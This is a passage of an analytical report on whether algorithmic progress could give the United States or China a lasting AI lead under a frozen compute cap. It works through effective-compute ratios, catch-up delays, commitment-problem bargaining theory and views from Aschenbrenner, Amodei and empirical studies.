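# Algorithmic Progress and AI Parity Between Rival States Under a Frozen Compute Cap

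## Compute caps, parity and effective compute

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing hardware that states may use for artificial intelligence, or on how they may use it. "Compute" can mean the work itself, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), or the stock of specialised chips that does the work. Proposals for AI arms control tend to start with compute because it is physical. Advanced chips come from a few factories, fill large buildings and draw a lot of electricity, so inspectors can count them. A better training method has no such physical form, yet it lets the same chips do more. AI capabilities can therefore keep improving under a hardware cap, and two rivals who sign one have to consider which of them the improvement will favour.

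The real-world rivals are the United States and China, and no such cap binds them. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The only guardrail US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described afterwards was that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The reported outcomes include no limit on chips or training. In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for safety coordination (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*,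 2026). Their next meeting is due in mid-December. The closest things to a cap are a draft agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, and several 2026 proposals to "pace" the most advanced development. Existing limits are one-sided. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

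### Training, running and experimenting

Developers use compute to train models, run them, and experiment with new methods. In training, they feed a model enormous amounts of data and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, until it performs well. One large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Running a trained model takes more compute for each answer or hour of work, so the total grows with the number of users and copies. Researchers also run experiments, mostly small ones, to find out which new methods are worth using in a large training run. Much algorithmic progress, meaning the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability, starts with these experiments.

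American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models (the most capable of their day), according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). RAND says the American advantage lies largely in the remaining compute, which gives the United States room to try more approaches, support several leading companies and deploy AI widely.

A lead in chips speeds up research less than it expands deployment. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the compute lead because researchers learn less from ten experiments run at once than from ten run in sequence, where each can build on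 the last. Deployment is much less limited by this, so a country with equally good models and nine times the chips can run roughly nine times as many AI workers.

A company can also stop serving some of its customers and use the chips that served them for research or a training run, and a state under a cap could order it to do so.

### How much compute each side has

Parrack puts the American advantage over China at about 9 to 1. Other recent figures are lower. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly 7 to 1. RAND's May 2025 chart gives the United States 77% and China 12%, a ratio of a little over 6 to 1. Scenarios in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, imply a ratio of 6 or 7 to 1 under present policy.

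Some of the spread probably comes from differences in what people count. Rhodium Group compares the chips installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including capacity they rent abroad. If the US has 90 units of compute and China has 10 on its own soil, the ratio is 9. If Chinese firms rent another 4 units in Southeast Asia, counting those lowers the ratio to 6.4, even though no one has built or moved any chips. Smuggled chips also lower the ratio and are harder to count.

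Even estimates of a single site's computing power are uncertain. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling units to estimate how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate what was inside. They estimate that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. The gap between the biggest sites therefore looks wider than the gap between the countries, which matters if the relevant measure is the largest possible training run.

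The ratio will also change. Rhodium Group models two American policies. The transactional policy lets Chinese firms rent US compute through American cloud companies, while the strict policy blocks renting, smuggling and licensed sales. The figures below are its estimates of how many times more compute the US would have than China under each policy.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
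|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Much of the bargaining between the two governments would be over a ratio that could range from 3 to 17 within four years. If China expects its factories to do well, a freeze today would keep it from narrowing the gap, but if it expects strict enforcement and slow factories, a freeze at seven or nine to one is a good offer. For now, China's output is far behind. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. This compares two companies, and Nvidia sells to much of the world, so it can't be read as a national ratio, but it suggests that the gap in new chips is wider than the gap in chips already installed.

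### What a "frozen" cap freezes

People use the phrase for agreements that would work quite differently.

**A halt to growth.** Each side keeps the chips it has and adds none. This needs no negotiation over numbers. The main objection is that it locks in whatever ratio holds on the day. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A halt also doesn't restrict how each state uses its chips, so a state could move them from serving customers to training and run a much larger job than before without acquiring more. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei's 910C chip does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, and Nvidia's B300 about 2.5 times. If a treaty counted chips and allowed replacements, a state could more than triple its compute by replacing 910Cs with B300s.

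**A cap on national stocks.** The treaty sets a limit for each side, which may differ from what that side has now. Equal limits would give the two sides equal hardware. If the US has nine times as much compute as China, coming down to China's level would mean switching off eight of every nine US chips. Bringing China up to the US level would mean letting it build more chips or selling them to it. The treaty would also have to specify how rented chips are counted, since those a Chinese company rents in Malaysia could count towards China's total, Malaysia's or neither. Each side could divide its compute as it chose among training models, running them and doing experiments.

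A **per-run ceiling** limits the operations in any single training run, but not the number of chips a state has. With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, Huawei's Horinger site would need about five weeks to reach the limit and Colossus 2 about two and a half days, assuming that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and that a training run gets 40% of that in practice. Over a year, the Chinese site could complete around ten such runs and the American one around 140. The American researchers would therefore learn far more about which methods work, and could apply what they learned to the next run under the same ceiling. The ceiling also doesn't restrict deployment.

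A fourth kind of limit, Parrack's example of pacing, would cap the compute that labs use for research and development while letting them continue to deploy AI. Of these designs, it would most directly affect the search for better algorithms. It would preserve or even enlarge the American advantage in deployment. If China put half of its one unit into research and the US matched that half unit out of its nine, the US would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. The cap also seems hard to verify, because a chip running an experiment looks from outside much like a chip serving customers.

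None of these limits the methods that either side uses.

### Effective compute

Researchers need a way to add better methods and more chips together, and the usual one is effective compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains it as follows. Take the training method of some base date and draw the curve of how capable the model becomes as training compute increases. Then introduce an improvement, such as better filtering of the training data. The new curve reaches the same capability with less compute, and the factor saved is the efficiency gain. So:

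effective compute = efficiency gain × physical compute

Suppose a state uses 100 units of compute for a training run. A year later, its researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with 25 units. The efficiency gain is 100/25, or 4. If they use 100 units with the new method, their effective compute is 4 × 100 = 400, because the old method would have needed 400 units to produce the same model. The state still has the same chips and hasn't broken any agreement about them.

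Most estimates put the real gain from algorithmic progress at several-fold a year. The term "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, since a good part of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms, but a hardware cap limits neither.

The formula simplifies by treating the gain as one number that holds at every size of run. Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning they save a larger factor of compute in larger runs, so two states could use the same method and the one with larger runs would gain more. The number also depends on the test of capability, and developers can tune a model to a test without improving it as much elsewhere. Labs in the same country use different methods, so a country's efficiency gain is at best an average. The definition also covers only training. A method that reduces the compute needed to run a finished model increases the number of copies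 a state can deploy, and has to be accounted for separately.

### Why parity matters to a bargain

Parity here means rough equality between two states in AI capability, or a ratio between them that both accept. An agreement can survive a good deal of inequality, but it may fail if the states expect the balance to change.

James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War is destructive, so there is normally some peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may still fail to reach it is the commitment problem, in which a state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. It will later be able to demand better ones, and no court will stop it. Its rival can foresee this and may act while it still has the advantage.

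For example, suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight in the first year, the winner takes all 200 and each side loses 10 from the war. The state that is now stronger would win with a probability of 70%, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to it and 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to the weaker state. Together they would get 180, which is 20 less than they could divide in peace.

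If the weaker state is rising and would win with a probability of 90% by the second year, it could then secure 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 by force, and a promise to accept less would not be believable. Even if it gave up everything in the first year, its rival could get at most 100 + 20 = 120 from peace. Attacking at once is worth 130, so the rival attacks, although both states could have done better. If the rising state's chances went up only to 70%, it could secure 60 by force, its rival could get as much as 140 from peace, and a deal would be possible. Both cases fit Powell's condition, because the amount the rising state can guarantee itself shifts by 30 in the first case (from 50 to 80), which is more than the 20 that peace saves, and by only 10 in the second.

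Under a compute cap, "attacking" might mean leaving the treaty, building chips in secret or sabotaging the other side's data centres. Peace saves both sides the cost and danger of an unrestrained race, and the more both governments fear that race, the larger a shift the agreement can absorb. A frozen ratio of 9 to 1 might hold if both had accepted it and expected it to last. An equal cap could collapse if one side expected the other to be four times ahead within a year, even if that expectation was wrong. Such a mistake would be easy to make, because photographs of a rival's cooling towers don't reveal its training methods. Algorithms therefore fit Fearon's other main explanation for war, which is private information that each side has reason to misrepresent.

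If two states have 100 units of compute each and only one has a method that makes compute four times as effective, their effective compute is 400 to 100. The stability of a cap therefore depends on whether such a gap could open once the hardware stops growing, and whether it would last long enough to matter.

One view is that algorithmic progress could give one state a lasting lead over its rival under a frozen compute cap. Leading developers keep their best methods private, the gains compound, and the lagging state can no longer make up for worse methods by buying more chips. A second view is that ideas spread too easily for anyone to keep such a lead. People change jobs, researchers publish, spies steal, and a rival who merely knows that something is possible has a head start on finding it, so the gap opens repeatedly and closes each time. A third view is that algorithms probably wouldn't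 keep improving at anything like their current rate. Finding better methods takes experiments, which need chips, and some of the best methods help only in very large runs, so a cap on hardware would slow algorithmic progress as well.

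## How efficiency gains change ratios, gaps and delays

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI can differ without contradicting each other, because some measure scores and others measure time. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that the two countries' best models were 2.7% apart in score, according to Stanford's AI Index. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A lead in effective compute can likewise be measured as a ratio, an absolute gap or a delay, and better algorithms affect each of these differently.

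The examples that follow use round numbers. Except where a named work supplies a figure, they are illustrations and not forecasts.

### Shared progress on unequal hardware

Suppose the larger state has 9 units of hardware and the smaller has 1, a treaty freezes both, and every new method reaches both states on the day someone finds it. Efficiency grows by a factor g each year, so after t years the larger state has 9 × g^t units of effective compute and the smaller has g^t. With g = 3:

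| Year | Larger state | Smaller state | Ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 27 | 3 | 9 | 24 |
| 2 | 81 | 9 | 9 | 72 |

The ratio stays at 9 because both sides grow by the same factor, while the absolute gap triples every year. The delay stays at two years. The smaller state reaches 9 units, its rival's starting level, in year two and 81 units in year four.

For any hardware ratio R, the smaller state has to multiply its effective compute by R to get to where its rival is now. It multiplies by g each year, so g^delay = R, which gives:

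delay = ln R / ln g

Faster progress widens the absolute gap and shortens the delay. With g = 10, the gap after two years is 800 units instead of 72, but the delay is only about 11 months. The table gives the delay in months for hardware ratios across the range of Rhodium Group's scenarios.

| Hardware ratio | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 38 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
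| 17 | 49 | 31 | 15 | 9 |

The speed of progress matters here at least as much as the hardware ratio, and it is much less certain. A best guess published by Epoch AI is that g is around 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. At a ratio of 9, that range gives delays from 7 months to more than three years.

A freeze also lengthens the delay. Suppose the larger state has 9 times the effective compute of the smaller one, and that before the treaty both states tripled their hardware and their efficiency every year. Their effective compute grew ninefold a year, so the smaller state was one year behind. Once the hardware stops growing, effective compute only triples each year, and the same ratio takes two years to cover. A smaller state that judged the treaty by the ratio would think its position unchanged, although it would now reach each new capability two years after its rival instead of one.

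### When one side copies the other

Now give both states equal hardware, and let one of them invent all the new methods while the other copies each of them after a lag of L years. The leader's efficiency at time t is g^t and the follower's is g^(t − L). Dividing one by the other gives the leader's advantage:

advantage = g^L

There is no t in the result, so the advantage doesn't keep growing. If the two states start level and the leader then stops sharing, the gap opens for the length of the lag and stays there. A lag of seven months gives an advantage of 1.9 times at g = 3 and 3.8 times at g = 10. (Epoch AI's seven months is a lag between finished models, which also reflects differences in hardware. The lag in methods alone could be shorter or longer.)

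When the states also differ in hardware, the hardware and methods ratios multiply, and the delays they cause add. A state with nine times the hardware and a seven-month lead in methods has 17 times its rival's effective compute at g = 3, which puts the rival 31 months behind. If the smaller state has the seven-month lead, the larger state has 4.7 times its effective compute. To match the larger state's effective compute, the smaller state would need to keep its methods two years ahead at g = 3, or 11 months ahead at g = 10.

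Economists have used this formula for sixty years. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why better-educated American farmers took up new techniques sooner. In their first model, the technology in use at time t is the best that existed w years earlier, and w is shorter where people are better educated. The technology in use therefore improves as fast as the best technology, but from a lower level, and the proportional gap is wider when the best technology improves faster.

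Nelson and Phelps dropped the fixed lag in their second model because people have more reason to adopt new techniques when they are further behind. In this model, the follower closes a constant fraction of the gap per unit of time. The ratio between leader and follower still settles at a constant, but it depends less on the speed of progress than it does under a fixed lag. Suppose the leader's level is 1.9 times the follower's when g = 3. If g rises to 10, the ratio rises to 2.9, where a fixed lag would give 3.8, and the follower's delay shrinks from seven months to five and a half. The second model seems more realistic for AI, since a government that was falling behind would put more people and money into catching up. Both models assume that the follower can eventually learn everything the leader knows.

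### When neither side learns from the other

Suppose instead that no algorithmic advances cross the border, so two states with equal hardware each rely on their own researchers. If one multiplies its efficiency by 4 each year and the other by 3, the ratio between them is (4/3)^t, which is 1.3 after one year, 2.4 after three and 4.2 after five. The ratio grows without limit, and the delay grows by about three months each year.

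A larger stock of hardware only delays the point at which the state with faster efficiency gains overtakes its rival. If that state starts with one ninth of its rival's hardware, it needs about seven and a half years to draw level.

The view that private algorithms could give one state a lasting lead holds only if growth is separate, in something close to this pattern, or if the lag is very long. The view that ideas spread too easily for that holds only if the rival copies with a short lag. In the first years of a treaty, it might be hard to tell which pattern held. At g = 4, a rival that only copies, seven months late, is soon behind by a factor of 2.2 and stays there. A rival that works entirely alone and improves threefold a year takes almost three years to fall that far behind. For most of that time, the rival working alone looks closer to parity than the copier, even though its disadvantage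 is permanent and still growing.

### The access effect and the performance effect

This way of thinking about efficiency comes from work on companies rather than rival states. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) examined what would happen if AI systems could learn as much from less data. They found two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance needs less data, so more firms can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of data yields better performance, which also helps the firms with the most data. They therefore found only partly correct the common expectation that better data efficiency would help small firms compete with large ones that had collected more data. If all firms have the same algorithms, their ranking stays the same.

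Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, apply the same analysis to developers' spending on compute. They illustrate the access effect with an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They then imagine a large investor, a middling company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the individual has it, the large investor has a better model.

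Pilz and colleagues assumed fixed budgets for simplicity, but noted that the largest developers were in fact raising theirs faster than anyone else. A cap on national compute stocks would make that assumption much more realistic. They also made the simplifying assumption that everyone gets each efficiency gain. This is harder to defend between rivals, and they noted that leading developers had become reluctant to publish their methods.

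Tucker and colleagues also distinguished gains that multiply what each side has from gains that add the same amount to both. All the examples so far have been multiplicative. Additive gains narrow the ratio. They suggested that additive gains could come from transfer learning, where a system trained on one body of data needs less of another. A comparable case for compute might be an open-weight model that both states can build on. If using it saves each of them 5 units of training compute, a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 14 to 6, or about 2.3 to 1. The benefit fades as the states train models far larger than the open-weight one.

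### Performance ceilings

Programs have been reading handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nine times the compute can't improve them much. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. As the leader approaches a ceiling, the performance effect weakens while the access effect continues, and followers catch up.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that something similar happens to language models in general. It compares a developer whose spending on compute grows about 3.6-fold a year with one that always has $1,000. The gap in their models' loss, the error in predicting text, widens at first and then shrinks, even though the gap in compute keeps growing, because each further multiplication of compute removes less error.

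The formula they used gives a rough estimate for a freeze. The avoidable part of the loss is inversely proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.155. If the larger state has nine times the effective compute, the smaller state's avoidable loss is 9^0.155, or about 1.4, times as high. At g = 3, shared progress cuts both states' avoidable loss by about 16% a year. The difference between them shrinks towards zero, but the ratio stays at about 1.4.

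Whether the shrinking difference or the constant ratio matters depends on what the AI is for. In an example from Tucker and colleagues, raising a system's accuracy on a task from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points, but it increases the average number of tasks the system completes before its first error from 99 to 999.

Long tasks have the same property. Suppose that error rates follow the avoidable loss, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the larger state's AI fails at 1% of steps while the smaller state's fails at 1.4%. On a job of 100 steps, the larger state's AI succeeds 37% of the time and the smaller state's 24%. If progress then cuts both error rates tenfold, the success rates on 100-step jobs rise to 90% and 87%, which is close enough to parity for most purposes. But a gap about as large as the original one appears on 1,000-step jobs, where the success rates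 are 37% and 25%.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general test. It calls a performance measure "meek" if the gap on it between a developer with fast-growing compute and one with slower-growing compute eventually closes, and "mighty" if the gap doesn't close. Every measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, is meek. A measure without a limit is meek only if it rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow. The length of task an AI can complete is mighty.

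Their test applies when one side's compute grows faster than the other's. Under a freeze with shared algorithms, both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate, and convergence is easier. If a capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the gap would stay constant at log R. The gap would eventually close if the capability rose steadily but more slowly than that, and would not close if it rose faster. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that general capability, inferred from many benchmarks at once, rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. If so, a frozen hardware ratio would produce a fixed gap in points on such a scale.

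### Workers, thresholds and contests

The ratio is the natural way to compare how many AI workers two states can run. If the larger state can run 9 million and the smaller 1 million, a shared ninefold gain in running efficiency raises these numbers to 81 million and 9 million, and the larger state still has 90% of their combined AI labour. A performance ceiling doesn't remove this advantage. Pilz and colleagues note that a developer whose models are no longer better than anyone else's can still run more copies, or faster ones, for instance to defend computer networks.

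For dangerous capabilities, the delay matters more. Suppose an AI can help a novice make a biological weapon once its developer has 27 units of effective compute. At g = 3, the larger state crosses that threshold after one year and the smaller after three. The larger state has two years to strengthen its defences or negotiate, and its ninefold lead in effective compute doesn't extend that time. At g = 10, it has 11 months. Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that where a capability has a ceiling or a threshold, restricting a rival's compute through export controls delays the rival but doesn't stop it permanently.

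Analysts usually estimate such delays from test scores, which convert only roughly into months. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of capabilities. It also reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. The two figures may differ because the highest score rose faster than its trend this year, or because jumps between releases distort one of the averages. A treaty that relied on a delay of a few months would have to allow for an error of about the same size.

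Direct contests are more complicated because only relative quality counts. If one state's AI attacks a network that the other's AI defends, the outcome depends on how the two systems compare, even if the defender's would have been excellent a year earlier. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading and lawsuits as examples of zero-sum competition, in which a small advantage can bring most of the reward. A ceiling may not help the smaller side much in such cases. Fogelson and colleagues observe that a cheap smartphone can now beat any human at chess. That level of play would still not be enough against a stronger chess program.

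For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AI systems to play Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board, and had saved versions of them play each other. Below perfect play, a system with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the time. The same result would occur if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. By that rule, a system with nine times its opponent's compute would win 90% of games, regardless of the total. With equal hardware, a side that copied its rival's methods seven months late would win about 35% of games at g = 3 and 21% at g = 10. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that playing strength also rises predictably with compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

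The advantage in Hex disappears when both players play perfectly, a level Jones's best systems reached on a 9×9 board. International rivalry has no obvious equivalent of perfect play, since each side can look for situations the other hasn't prepared for. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson exempt adversarial settings of this kind from their own argument.

The results from Hex support using the ratio, but they may not carry over to states. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two formulas for the chance of winning a conflict. In one, the chance depends on the ratio of the two sides' resources:

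chance of winning = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the resources, and m sets how strongly an advantage counts. With m = 1, this is the random-number rule. In the other formula, the chance depends on the difference:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C₁ − C₂)))

Suppose effective compute is the resource in both formulas, and it grows over two years from 9 units against 1 to 81 against 9, as in the example. The ratio formula with m = 1 keeps the larger state's chance at 90%, while the difference formula with k = 0.05 raises it from 60% to 97%. Under the difference formula, perfectly shared progress therefore cuts the smaller state's chance from 40% to 3%. Expecting such a shift in power can lead a state to abandon a bargain early, even though no one has broken the treaty or kept a method secret.

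Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited idealised conditions, with full information and a uniform battlefield. He thought the difference formula suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. A board game is close to the idealised conditions, unlike a conflict between two nuclear-armed states.

If C in the difference formula stands for the logarithm of effective compute, the formula becomes identical to the ratio formula, with k in place of m. So the disagreement is partly about whether ten times the effective compute makes an AI force ten times as powerful or adds one more step of capability. Adding a step seems right for the quality of a single model. The power of a force made up of many copies may grow closer to tenfold, in which case the absolute gap could matter.

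### Gains that grow with the size of the run

So far we have assumed that a new method multiplies both sides' effective compute by the same factor. Scale-dependent innovations don't, because they steepen the curve of capability against the logarithm of compute instead of shifting the whole curve sideways.

Suppose both states learn of such a method on the same day, and it makes training 4 times as efficient in the smaller state's runs and 8 times as efficient in the larger state's. The smaller state's effective compute rises from 1 to 4 and the larger state's from 9 to 72. The ratio between them doubles from 9 to 18, although neither state has added chips.

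More generally, if the efficiency gain is proportional to the size of the run raised to some power s, a ratio of R between the sizes of two runs becomes R^(1 + s). With s = 0.2, a ratio of 9 becomes 14. A second method of the same kind, whose gain also depended on the physical size of the run, would raise the ratio to about 22. The delay grows too, so the smaller state would fall further behind in ratio, gap and delay even if these ideas spread instantly.

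Small experiments provide some evidence for gains like these. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a weak level of performance and 29 times less to reach a stronger one. Those levels don't correspond to American and Chinese training runs, so the figures show the direction of the effect but can't be used as multipliers for the two countries. Most of the smaller improvements tested in the paper gave about the same gain at every size.

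The advantage depends on the size of a state's training runs, not its total stock of compute. Two states with 100 units each would gain equally if both trained one model at a time on half their chips. If one of them split its 50 units equally among five competing companies, its largest run would be a fifth the size of its rival's, and with s = 0.2 it would gain about 28% less from the new method. A per-run ceiling that both states reached would remove the difference, but a freeze on national stocks at 9 to 1 would leave it in place, and each new scale-dependent method would widen the ratio the two governments had agreed to.

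## The case that private algorithms let one side pull ahead

People who expect a lasting lead under a cap start by arguing that, with hardware frozen, researchers in the two states would compete mainly on methods, and whoever found a good one would have a strong reason to hide it. The method would have the same effect as extra chips that inspectors could not count, and the rival might not find out until a surprisingly good model appeared.

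Until about 2022, AI companies published most of what they learned, including the Transformer and the rules for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data, so anyone with enough chips could build a model not far behind the best. The leading companies now publish much less, and most progress at the frontier happens inside them.

### Secrets worth more than chips

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. He thought that the algorithmic breakthroughs of the next few years would matter more than a cluster of chips 10 or 100 times larger. Training had been getting about three times as efficient each year, with other improvements on top of that, and he expected American companies to be years ahead if they could keep their methods secret. He guessed that US export controls made computing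 about three times as expensive for Chinese companies, and argued that American companies were leaking methods worth just as much, with hardly any security to prevent it.

A state whose rival copies after a fixed lag needs a long lead to gain advantages this large. If efficiency rises 3.2-fold a year, a tenfold advantage takes a two-year lead and a hundredfold advantage takes four years, or somewhat less with the other improvements. Actual leads have been shorter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as writing in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a lead of that length is equivalent to having 1.8 to 3.2 times the compute, even if it comes entirely from methods rather than hardware.

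This doesn't refute him, because he expected the secrets to leak unless companies guarded them far better. His prediction that Chinese spies would target AI companies has come true, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted in Varun (2026), *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*. A gap of a few months is roughly what his argument implies if security is poor. Nobody has yet observed the well-guarded lead he had in mind.

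Aschenbrenner thought AI companies could guard their secrets mainly because quantitative trading firms do. An employee could give away such a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms keep it. He estimated that only dozens of people at an AI company need to know the details of any one breakthrough. But trading firms don't usually have to resist a foreign intelligence service that has made stealing their formulas a national priority, and Aschenbrenner accepted that AI companies would need government help to resist one.

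Another of his arguments doesn't rely on multipliers. He expected companies to run out of new text for training, after which larger runs of the old kind would achieve little. A rival without the replacement method would be stuck, however many chips it had. One replacement he had in mind was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI released a preview of its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with similar results, four months later. Amodei thought R1 had been cheap to produce because every company was still spending little on the new stage of training, and he expected this to change quickly as they spent more. The one clear test of the argument therefore went against it, though under conditions that made catching up easier.

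*爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a report for Tencent's technology news service, describes the letter Aschenbrenner sent to investors on 24 November. In it he says that algorithmic progress is now two to three times as fast as before, mainly because AI helps with the research, and that the same number of chips can train stronger models. If the earlier speed was the 3.2-fold a year he used in 2024, efficiency now rises between 10-fold and 32-fold a year. A one-year lead in methods would then be equivalent to having 10 to 32 times the compute, so his original claim would no longer require a lead of several years.

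Aschenbrenner has money at stake in this, since Anthropic is his fund's largest private holding. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still backs the company in the letter, even after the fund lost 65% in a quarter. The fund also holds memory-chip makers and power suppliers, so he doesn't seem to be betting that algorithms will replace hardware.

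### Why better methods don't free up chips

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, that companies don't cut back on chips when a model comes to need less compute. DeepSeek had just come close to American performance at lower cost, and some people concluded that restricting chips had become pointless.

Amodei described new methods as compute multipliers. Leading companies often find small ones of about 1.2 times, sometimes one of about 2, and once in a while one of about 10. He guessed that together they made training about four times as efficient each year. Eight of the small ones would be enough to produce that gain. This supports the case for a private lead, because a rival that stole two or three of the eight would still be well behind.

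In Dario Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. After a fourfold gain in efficiency, a company can get the 40% model for $2.5 million, or keep spending $10 million and solve about 52%. Companies choose the second option and also raise their budgets, because smarter models are so valuable. In a March 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that spending was growing about tenfold a year despite the fourfold fall in costs.

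Companies look for efficiency whether or not chips are scarce. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that the leading American companies constantly optimise within fixed compute budgets. Both sides would therefore keep looking for efficiency gains under a cap, and both would use whatever they found to build better models.

The freeze would, however, remove the usual remedy for having worse methods. In an open race, a company whose methods are four times less efficient than its rival's can buy four times the chips, which takes about seven months at tenfold growth a year. Under a cap on chip stocks, a state could only take chips from other uses. If it had been using a tenth of its chips for its largest run, it could use four tenths and cancel a fourfold disadvantage. But it would have fewer chips left for experiments and deployment, and it couldn't quadruple the share again the next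 year.

Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, considered export controls the most important factor in whether China would match the United States, because more chips produce a better model at any level of efficiency. He also thinks methods are valuable, and spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", which he suspected spies of stealing. But if efficiency improves fourfold a year, as he estimates, a lead of 6 to 12 months in methods is equivalent to 2 to 4 times the compute, much less than the ninefold hardware advantage that Parrack considers the real American edge. A private lead of that size would matter much more under a treaty that gave both states equal hardware than under one that froze today's ratio.

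Amodei's recent essays don't propose such a treaty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and called on companies and governments to slow down. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wants coordination with China on safety, limits on how far AI systems can speed up their own development, and continued export controls. These measures would slow the use of new methods while preserving the American advantage in chips.

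### Evidence from 809 models

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei measured how much private methods differ. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

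log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds of a score y are ln(y / (1 − y)), so a score of 50% has log-odds of 0 and a score of 69% has log-odds of about 0.8. The period effect is the same for all models released at around the same time, and represents progress that all developers share. The developer effect is the same for all of one company's models, and the model effect is whatever remains.

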